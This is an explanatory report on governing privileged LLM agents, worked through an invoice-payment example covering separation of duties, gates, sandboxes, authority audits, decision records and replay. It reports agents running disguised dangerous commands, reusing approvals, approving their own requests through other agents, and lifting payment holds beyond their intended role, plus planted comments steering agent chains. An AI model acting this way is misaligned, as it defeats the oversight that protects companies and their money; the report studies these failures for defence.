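*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the effect of separating duties when an agent can run commands on a computer. The design has four roles: a planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs it, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log. Jing tested 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a dangerous command and 54 harmless tasks.

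| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a program can change. Adding the sandbox reduced successful attacks from 36 to 9, so dividing the roles provided only part of the protection. A payment gateway that can pay only confirmed accounts would similarly protect the invoice company, limiting the damage even if every earlier check failed.

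The sandbox also caused all the refusals. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate approved six harmless tasks that the sandbox then blocked. Matching the two lists might prevent many of these refusals.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) had an effect. But these weren't the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close agreement between the two rates may be partly luck. One person ran the whole study on a single Windows computer.

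Tests that executed real actions exposed faults that design review had missed. An early version of the system checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In two of seven trials, a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. Another version let the agent use the same approval twice. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file and made it usable only once.

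The same idea works outside programming. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a company's database. A user's approval covers one tool with one exact set of inputs, so if the agent changes the date range, it needs a new approval. The prototype handled ten planned faults correctly, though that is a small number. At the invoice company, an approval to pay 12,600 euros into one account would likewise not cover a payment into another.

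### When agents approve one another

Jing also told three hosted language models to seek approval before any dangerous action. By Jing's count, they permitted 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks. This count includes cases in which a model asked for approval, because Jing assumes that the same agent would then grant its own request. The result therefore doesn't measure how often the models ignored the instruction, but it does show that requesting approval offers little protection when nobody independent reviews the request.

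Having a second agent approve or reject the request may not help. As Kovrr notes, separation of duties works because a person can't approve their own request, but agents can approve their own by routing them through each other. Suppose the invoice company adds a reviewing agent that uses the same language model as the paying agent and reads only the paying agent's summary. The log then shows two approvals, even though only the paying agent has read the invoice.

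An independent reviewer can catch far more wrong payments than one that repeats the paying agent's mistakes. If the paying agent gets 20 payments in 1,000 wrong and an independent reviewer misses one mistake in ten, 2 wrong payments get through. If the reviewer repeats the paying agent's mistakes, close to 20 get through.

Some designs use agents to check other agents. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) separates the roles of planner, executor and critic, and only a critic with a veto, not the agent that wrote the code, can approve it as finished. ctoadvisor argues in *Agentic Separation of duties* that the agents also need different underlying models and different owners. This seems sensible, since two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, but Jing did not test agents that cooperate to get around a rule. For payments, it is safer to leave final approval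 to a person or a fixed rule that the paying agent can't influence, and to give a reviewing agent the original documents.

### Labels that say what an output is for

The footer in Meta's incident didn't settle whether the answer was a draft for one engineer or advice that others could act on. A label is more useful if it gives the output's status as well as its source. For the 12,600-euro invoice, the accountant's screen could look like this:

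| Label | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Invoice 12,600 euros; order 12,000 euros | Copied from the documents |
| Explanation | "Agreed freight surcharge", with the clause from the order | Language model |
| Recommendation | Release, chosen from release, hold and escalate | Trained policy |
| Decision | None yet | Accountant |

For an invoice of 8,400 euros, the policy's choice would be the decision, so the software has to set the label according to the amount. Where one component proposes and another selects, the screen should name both. If the language model proposes marking a discrepancy as resolved and a clerk accepts, the buyer who authorises this needs to know that the model proposed it. Otherwise the buyer may assume the clerk worked it out from the documents.

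Microsoft (2026) describes a system whose developers sorted every output field into one of two classes. The software copies fields in the first class from the source without a model, and a language model fills in the rest. Sorting the fields takes some analysis at the start, but it removes a source of errors as well as identifying it, because the model can't mistype an amount that the software copies.

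K3S's *Hybrid architectures* recommends showing the user how the model interpreted a request before the system does anything important, for example "Interpreted as: items below safety stock" at a particular warehouse. The message takes up one line on the screen and lets a user who meant another warehouse correct the interpretation.

Labels are easily lost when someone forwards an explanation by email or another agent summarises it. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore propose that every message between agents carry a header stating its origin and the source of its instructions, and that summaries keep this header. A label can also become untrue, because a "recommendation" is in effect a decision once the accountant stops checking it.

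### Explanations tied to the stored decision

*Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations* describes a team that ran the same inputs through its system repeatedly. The decision stayed the same, but the language model's explanation varied, and in one run it cited context that was missing from the inputs. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

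The team then had ordinary code make each decision and store it in a "Decision Packet". A packet contains the decision, the rules that applied, the inputs used, short statements of the reasons, and tags for any uncertainty, such as "stale" or "conflict". The language model turns the packet into readable text but can't change it. Before anyone sees the text, software outside the model applies three tests:

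1. The decision in the text must match the packet exactly.
2. The text must mention every uncertainty tag.
3. The text must not introduce a person, threshold or reason that is absent from the packet or the inputs.

A hypothetical packet for the invoice company contains the decision "hold", the reason "bank account not confirmed", and the tag "conflict". An explanation that the company held the payment "because the amount exceeds the order" would pass the first test and fail the other two. Without the third test, an accountant might check the amount, find that it matches the order, and release the money to the wrong account.

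The third test is also the hardest to automate, and the article doesn't explain how the software recognises a new reason in free text. For routine cases, a company could avoid the problem by using fixed sentences with blanks for names and amounts.

The new structure slowed the team at first because developers had to write out reasons and settle the order of the rules. Replaying old cases then exposed a mistake in that order. A rule about high risk could run before a rule that should always deny, although each had passed its own tests. The article doesn't report how many bad explanations the checks caught.

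A trained policy is harder to explain because there is no list of applied rules to record. Its packet can hold the inputs and the score for each action, but any sentence about why the scores came out that way may be guesswork. A method used by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues could help. Their gate changes one fact, recomputes the verdict and reports the result, for example that an allowed action would go to review if a certain document were missing. The invoice company could rerun its policy in the same way and tell the accountant, "With a confirmed account, the policy would have selected release," which describes the policy's behavior without guessing at its reasons.

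### What public guidance asks for

Governments have begun to recommend some of these practices. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes a framework that asks organisations to limit agents' autonomy and access from the start, define when a person must give approval, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and inform and train users. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that companies should divide responsibilities among decision-makers, product teams and security staff, and use contracts to divide them with outside suppliers.

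The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how companies should issue, update and revoke the cryptographic keys agents use to prove their identity. NIST (2026) also asked for views on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means being able to prove who took an action if they later deny it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working solutions.

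Neither effort yet gives the invoice company a technical standard to build to. The Australian government has also published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analytical framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries. The framework will matter to the company once its suppliers send invoices through their own agents.

### Approval fatigue

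Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also warns of automation bias, Fintech News Singapore reports. When people have to approve too many mostly harmless actions, they pay less attention, and this approval fatigue adds to the problem.

A strict gate can overload reviewers. Suppose the invoice company has 240 sound invoices a week and its gate sends 30 out of every 80 to review, the same share as VeriWeave in the test with human judges. The accountant would review 90 sound invoices a week, which takes seven and a half hours at five minutes each. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams in this position may bypass the gate or approve mechanically. They suggest tracking unnecessary reviews, waiting times and each reviewer's workload, and writing more specific rules for low-risk cases. The gate would still deny forbidden actions and send unknown ones to a person.

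In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, proposes that people review outcomes instead of approving each action, and that agents start with suggestions and gain autonomy in stages. In his example, an agent repairs a network at night and a person checks a summary of all its changes in the morning. Reviewing changes afterward could work for a network setting that staff can restore, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal.

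Darapaneni and colleagues let an agent take reversible actions within its budget without asking, but have a person review irreversible ones first. They add that an action can look reversible in a database when it is not, since a recalled email may already have been read. The rule would let the invoice company's accountant skip reviewing most category changes and concentrate on payments and bank accounts.

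An unanswered request also needs a safe result. In Jing's design, the system refuses a request that goes unanswered for a fixed time, and the log doesn't attribute that refusal to any person. An overworked accountant therefore delays payments instead of letting them through unchecked. Suppliers will complain about delays, whereas unchecked payments might go unnoticed. This doesn't help if the accountant clicks "approve" without looking. To detect that, the company could occasionally add deliberately faulty test payments to the queue, with the gateway set to block them, and count how many the accountant catches.

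## How can an auditor establish who could decide and who did?

Suppose the trained policy holds an 8,400-euro invoice because of a doubtful freight surcharge, and the money leaves the company's account that evening anyway. An auditor has to find out who or what could have lifted the hold, and who or what did. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. The language model may be able to lift holds even if the log contains no case of it doing so. And if four people and two programs can lift holds, a list of them won't identify which one acted.

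The auditor can find out who could decide by testing the system as it is set up, but needs records from the day of the payment to find out who did.

### Outcomes and coalitions

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from outcomes instead of permissions. An outcome is a result that matters, together with a test for whether it has happened, such as "the supplier's account has received the money". Requesting and approving the payment only contribute to that outcome.

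Principals are the people and components that hold permissions. A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if its members can bring it about without anyone else. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any one member would make it insufficient. For a 12,600-euro invoice, the policy, the accountant and a clerk are sufficient, but the clerk isn't needed, so the minimal sufficient coalition is the policy and the accountant.

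The auditor lists the outcomes that matter, finds the minimal coalitions for each, and calculates three measures. System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about:

*v* = achievable outcomes / all listed outcomes

Authority Separation is the average number of principals that an achievable outcome requires. With *m*(*x*) as the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, it is:

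*m̄* = sum of *m*(*x*) over the achievable outcomes / number of achievable outcomes

Principal Authority is a score for each principal *p*. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes *p*. For *n* listed outcomes, the score is:

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σₓ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition.

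### The invoice audit

The auditor builds a copy of the invoice system with a simulated bank and tests four outcomes.

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient coalition | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new invoice of up to 10,000 euros | Policy | 1 |
| Pay a new invoice above 10,000 euros | Policy and accountant | 2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | – |
| Lift the hold on an invoice | Language model | 1 |

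Nobody can change bank details in this system because they are in a separate database, which this audit doesn't cover. The last row differs from the company's specification, which lets the model propose that a discrepancy is resolved but leaves the decision to a clerk and a buyer. In practice, the gateway lifts the hold as soon as the model writes "resolved" in its field. The clerk and the buyer still enter their confirmation in another field, but the gateway never reads it. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "Decorative Check", a check that the system records but that has no effect.

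The measures follow from the table:

- System Authority is 3/4, because three of the four outcomes are achievable.
- Authority Separation is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3.
- The policy's score is (1 + 1/2)/4 = 0.375.
- The accountant's score is (1/2)/4 = 0.125.
- The language model's score is 1/4 = 0.25.

On this list, the model has twice the accountant's authority, even though it is supposed to be an interpreter. If the company makes the gateway wait for the clerk and the buyer instead, System Authority stays at 3/4 and Authority Separation rises to 5/3. The model's score drops to zero, and the clerk and the buyer get 0.125 each.

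The scores depend heavily on which outcomes are listed. Each outcome has the same weight, so adding ten trivial ones would change every score without changing the system. Chen and colleagues treat equal weighting as a convention and allow other weightings. A manager will probably learn more from the table of coalitions than from the averages.

The entries in the table also require different kinds of evidence. One successful test proves that a coalition is sufficient, but to write "none", the auditor has to argue that every possible route fails, and may overlook one. The true System Authority can therefore be higher than measured, and an achievable outcome may need fewer principals than the audit found. A principal's score can be too high or too low.

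Routes that are only occasionally available also count. If the system lets the policy pay large invoices alone whenever the accountant's queue is full, then paying a large invoice requires only one principal, even if the queue is full just one afternoon a year.

### A second agent is not always a second check

Suppose the company runs a second copy of the policy to clear a backlog. Either copy can now pay small invoices, so each scores 0.375 and the original loses no authority. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication.

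The company could instead use authority separation and require a reviewing agent to approve every small payment. The original policy's score would fall to (1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.25, because it could no longer pay anything alone, and the reviewing agent would score 0.125. Both changes add an agent, but only the reviewing agent makes it harder for one faulty component to send money.

Principal Authority measures what each principal can do, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. With two copies of the policy, all the principals' scores add up to 1.125. Dividing a fixed total between the copies would wrongly suggest that the second copy had weakened the first.

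### What the method found in programming agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run software. They examined 13 configurations against 599 outcomes, including deleting files, reading credentials and deploying applications. They inspected the source code and tested the operations in simulated environments. The table shows seven of the 13 configurations.

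| Configuration | System Authority | Authority Separation | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approval | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
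| Gemini CLI, Plan | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

Switching Codex to Full Access mainly changed whether the assistant needed the user's agreement. With user approval switched on, the assistant could achieve 53% of the achievable outcomes alone and needed the user for the rest. In Full Access, it could achieve all of them alone, while the number of achievable outcomes rose only from 597 to 599.

An auditor can't rely on a mode's name to tell what an agent could do. OpenCode's Plan and Build modes gave the agent authority over exactly the same outcomes, although a manager might reasonably expect Plan to be safer because it restricts ordinary file editing. That restriction closed one route and left others open. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, reduced the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

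An agent's name also doesn't reliably show what it can do. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, had the same score as the main agent. In one Codex mode, a language model called Guardian reviews requests in the user's place, but it could also bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, most of them reads. A company should check what a reviewing agent can do alone before counting it as a safeguard.

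These results concern particular versions of programming agents, whose general-purpose tools can produce a great many outcomes. A payment gateway with five narrow functions may have fewer hidden routes. The study measures whether an agent can use a route, and doesn't estimate how often it does or how much harm would follow. It also gives reviewers full credit however careless they are, because the researchers supplied the approvals as test inputs. For example, the invoice company's accountant could approve every payment without reading it and still score 0.125.

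### A decision record, field by field

The audit shows that the language model could have lifted the hold on the 8,400-euro invoice. To find out whether it did, the auditor needs a decision record, a stored account of that one decision. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Hold lifted on an 8,400-euro invoice, 2 October, 18:42 |
| Source of the instruction | The words "freight as agreed" on the supplier's invoice |
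| Inputs | Invoice; purchase order, version 2; supplier history on that date |
| Interpretation | "Agreed freight surcharge", with the versions of the model and prompt |
| Proposer | Language model |
| Alternatives | Keep the hold; escalate |
| Selector | Language model, by writing "resolved" |
| Objections | The trained policy selected "hold" at 14:05 |
| Rule and authoriser | Gateway rule 12, version 3; no person approved |
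| Executor and effect | Gateway; 8,400 euros sent, receipt confirmed by the bank |
| Way to reverse it | Recover the money from the supplier |
| Links | Records of the original hold and of the payment |

The separate entries for proposer, selector and authoriser matter most here, because a log that recorded only which account sent the money would name the gateway, which merely followed a rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) rejects such records as insufficient for agents. The record it describes includes the policy clauses behind the decision, so that the auditor can trace a disputed payment to the rule that allowed it. It also includes a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out its instruction.

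The objections field is easy to leave out because a decision can go ahead without it. The model in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) keeps dissenting views and warnings alongside the final recommendation. In the invoice case, the system contained a reason for caution, the policy's earlier "hold", but nobody was required to read it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that developers log the plans an agent rejected.

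Claims about the world and the decisions based on them should have separate records. *TRACE* (2026) gives each claim its own record and records the action separately, after the acting component has read the claim. In its worked example, which uses made-up values, a controller decides whether to dispatch a boat, and a prediction about the route doesn't count as permission to leave. At the invoice company, "the surcharge was agreed" and "the hold is lifted" would likewise be two entries. If someone later finds that the model misread the purchase order, they add a revision and leave the old entry in place, so the auditor can still see what the system relied on that evening.

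### Stored answers and replay

The auditor can test a record by running the case again, but a language model may give a different answer the second time. Storing the model's answers, as Handschuh and colleagues require, avoids this problem. When the same request comes up again, the software returns the stored answer, so the rules can run without the model.

For the disputed invoice, a replay has four steps:

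1. Load the inputs and the model's stored answer.
2. Load the versions of the rules and the trained policy that were in force on 2 October.
3. Run them again with the payment connection switched off.
4. Compare the result with the recorded action.

An auditor needs the old versions to explain past decisions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues replay a past request under the policy that governed it at the time, and evaluate new requests under the current one. If the company has since corrected the gateway rule, a replay under the new rule would keep the hold and would not explain why the October payment went through. That replay is still useful because it shows that the correction works.

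A matching replay confirms that the recorded inputs and rules lead to the recorded action. It can't show that the model read the purchase order correctly, and it can miss changes made to an answer before it was stored. Handschuh and colleagues call one such fault "Silent Rule Override". In the hackathon system that recorded "yes" when its judging model was unreachable, a function also rewrote the model's replies before the rules received them, and settled some "unclear" verdicts by matching patterns in the text. The only trace was a note in the reason field. A replay from the rewritten reply would still match, so the record also has to contain the original reply.

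Someone could also edit the record afterwards. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues link each record to the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *R*ᵢ)

*R*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. If a clerk alters record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company needs to keep the latest one somewhere else or sign it with a protected key. The chain also cannot detect a record that was false from the start.

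### Following a decision through several agents

When several agents handle a case, their logs may each be orderly but not fit together. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends organising logs into causal decision paths, which connect the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations behind an action. The Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent. This rule is easier to apply within one company than between a buyer and a supplier that each run their own coordinating software.

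In the design by Darapaneni and colleagues, every handoff leaves a record of the rights requested, granted and removed, the source of the instruction, and a time limit and budget (such as 15 minutes and five steps). An auditor should be able to use these records to establish why an action happened, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it involved, who approved it, and what changed.

Each message has to carry a record of its source because text can influence models that never read it. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) tested chains of three commercial language models that judged whether a Taiwanese official should be recalled. Each model passed only its position and a reason to the next. Planted comments shifted the judgement of a model that read them. Hiding the comments from the later models cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs, so almost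 half of it remained in models that had never seen the comments. An auditor who checked only the last model's inputs would find nothing suspicious.

An auditor can also use lineage to distinguish two mistakes that look the same in the output. If the language model wrongly reported that a surcharge had been agreed, it may never have received the clause ruling it out, or it may have received the clause and contradicted it. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish these cases with two scores, one for whether the retrieved text contained what the answer needed and one for whether the answer followed from that text. In a simulation of 600 wrong answers with planted causes, their rule based on these scores identified the right cause 91% of the time. In practice, another model would estimate the scores and could get them wrong.

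A complete log creates a problem of its own because it is a new store of personal and commercial data. Darapaneni and colleagues propose treating an output as a record once somebody stores it outside the session, sends it on, or relies on it. The system would keep the full text of records and of any output whose request a gate denied or sent to review. For all other outputs, it would keep only the structure of the event and a fingerprint of the content. The company would then have the full text for the disputed invoice, but not for every draft the model discarded. The drawback is that an auditor may later want one of those drafts.

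### Changing the interpretation to see whether the action changes

Even a good record may leave the real influence unclear. It might name the trained policy as the selector of 190 payments when the policy had merely followed the language model's category each time. The auditor can find out by changing the category and rerunning the policy:

1. Take the stored inputs of 190 released invoices in the "agreed freight surcharge" category.
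2. Rerun the policy without any change, to confirm that it releases all 190 again.
3. Change only the category, to "unexplained", and keep the amount, the supplier's history and the version of the policy.
4. Rerun the policy and count the payments it now holds.
5. Restore the category and repeat the test with a different supplier history.

Suppose the new category turns 171 of the 190 releases into holds, while the new history changes only 19. The policy still selected every payment, but 90% of these releases depended on the model's reading. The company would know that its policy relied mostly on that reading, even if it had believed the policy weighed several factors.

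The choice of replacement affects the result. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which studies messages that language models send each other as internal numbers, compares the real message both with no message and with one from a different case, keeping everything else about the receiving model fixed. If the invoice policy releases payments under any category and holds them only when the field is empty, it is responding only to whether a category is present. Replacements can also create cases that never occur, such as "unexplained" beside a signed agreement, and the policy's behaviour in those cases may mean little.

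Counting only the cases where the action changes misses smaller effects. If the new category lowers the score for "release" from 0.82 to 0.61 but "release" still scores highest, the action stays the same. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) therefore measures how much a substitution changes the probability of the later output.

In a longer run, the auditor has to decide what may change after the substitution. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the later steps, and looks for replacements that make the run succeed. *EDGE* (2026) repairs a suspected mistake but keeps all tool results at their original values, which isolates the mistake's effect on the agent's later reasoning. At the invoice company, a corrected reading might prompt an agent to look up the purchase order again. Only *CausalFlow*'s method would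 include the benefit of that new look-up.

If a language model selects the action, some choices will change between runs even without a substitution, as they did when Han and colleagues reran the same requests. The auditor should therefore run the unchanged cases several times to measure how often the choices vary, and attribute only the changes beyond that rate to the substitution.

Using a model to predict the result takes less computation. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) replaces one source, such as a suspicious email, with neutral text and uses a judging model to predict whether the agent would still make the same tool call. This requires one extra model call for each source tested. The judging model also outputs a confidence score, which isn't a calibrated probability. Because the method removes one source at a time, it could miss the influence of two emails that contain the same instruction,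 since either would be enough to trigger the tool call.

These tests don't work on the accountant, who can't approve the same payment again without remembering the first time. The closest substitute is to give similar cases to different staff and show only some of them the model's explanation.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

If an auditor asks the language model why it lifted the hold, the model generates a new answer from the case and the question, perhaps "the surcharge matches the freight terms". Nothing guarantees that this answer describes what produced the earlier action.

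Reasons written before the action are somewhat better evidence, because they can affect what the model writes next. But the action doesn't always follow from them, as Sun's search experiment showed.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to test such reasons. The method replaces one step of the agent's written reasoning with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the new answer with the old. For the disputed invoice, the auditor could change "the order allows this surcharge" to "the order forbids this surcharge". If the model still writes "resolved", the original sentence probably didn't determine the outcome. It may still have contributed, because another sentence may have supported the same conclusion or the model may have corrected the contradiction.

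Written reasoning is still worth storing because it can point the auditor to a document or a misunderstanding that the other fields don't reveal. The auditor can then check that lead by changing the document and rerunning the case.

### Comparing granted and practised authority

Records and tests show individual decisions, but a company may want to know whether its overall division of authority matches the documented one. *The Authority Resolution Framework*, by the independent researcher Parviz Shariff, proposes a way to measure the difference. It describes each grant of authority with six elements: an actor, an action, an object, the context in which the grant applies, the chain of justification behind it, and a "DNA-Coefficient" that expresses how far practice departs from the documents.

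Shariff proposes that the company estimate it by comparing the decision log with the documented rights, analysing who influences whom in the organisation, and questioning staff in a structured way.

Suppose the invoice company's table gives the accountant authority over large payments, and the log contains 60 approvals. In 45 of them, the accountant approved within ten seconds of opening the model's explanation and never opened the purchase order. A crude measure of the gap would be 45/60, or 75%, though this share is only an illustration and not Shariff's coefficient. Chen and colleagues' method would not detect this problem, because the payment still can't go through without the accountant. The log alone could also mislead, since the accountant may have already read the purchase orders on paper, but the auditor could settle this by asking.

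Fourth, an auditor can examine who controls an agent's objectives and permissions. Shariff argues that power stays inside an organisation that uses agents but moves to the people who set those objectives and permissions. At the invoice company, that could be a programmer who has never approved an invoice but adjusts the cost the agent assigns to a delayed payment.

Shariff says the framework is a proposal that has not been validated, and had planned a pilot but not run one. A score would count only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it independently. This might catch errors that one department would miss, but all three could still agree on a score that doesn't measure what they think it does. Until somebody has tested the coefficient, the company would do better to compare its log with its table of roles and ask staff about the differences.
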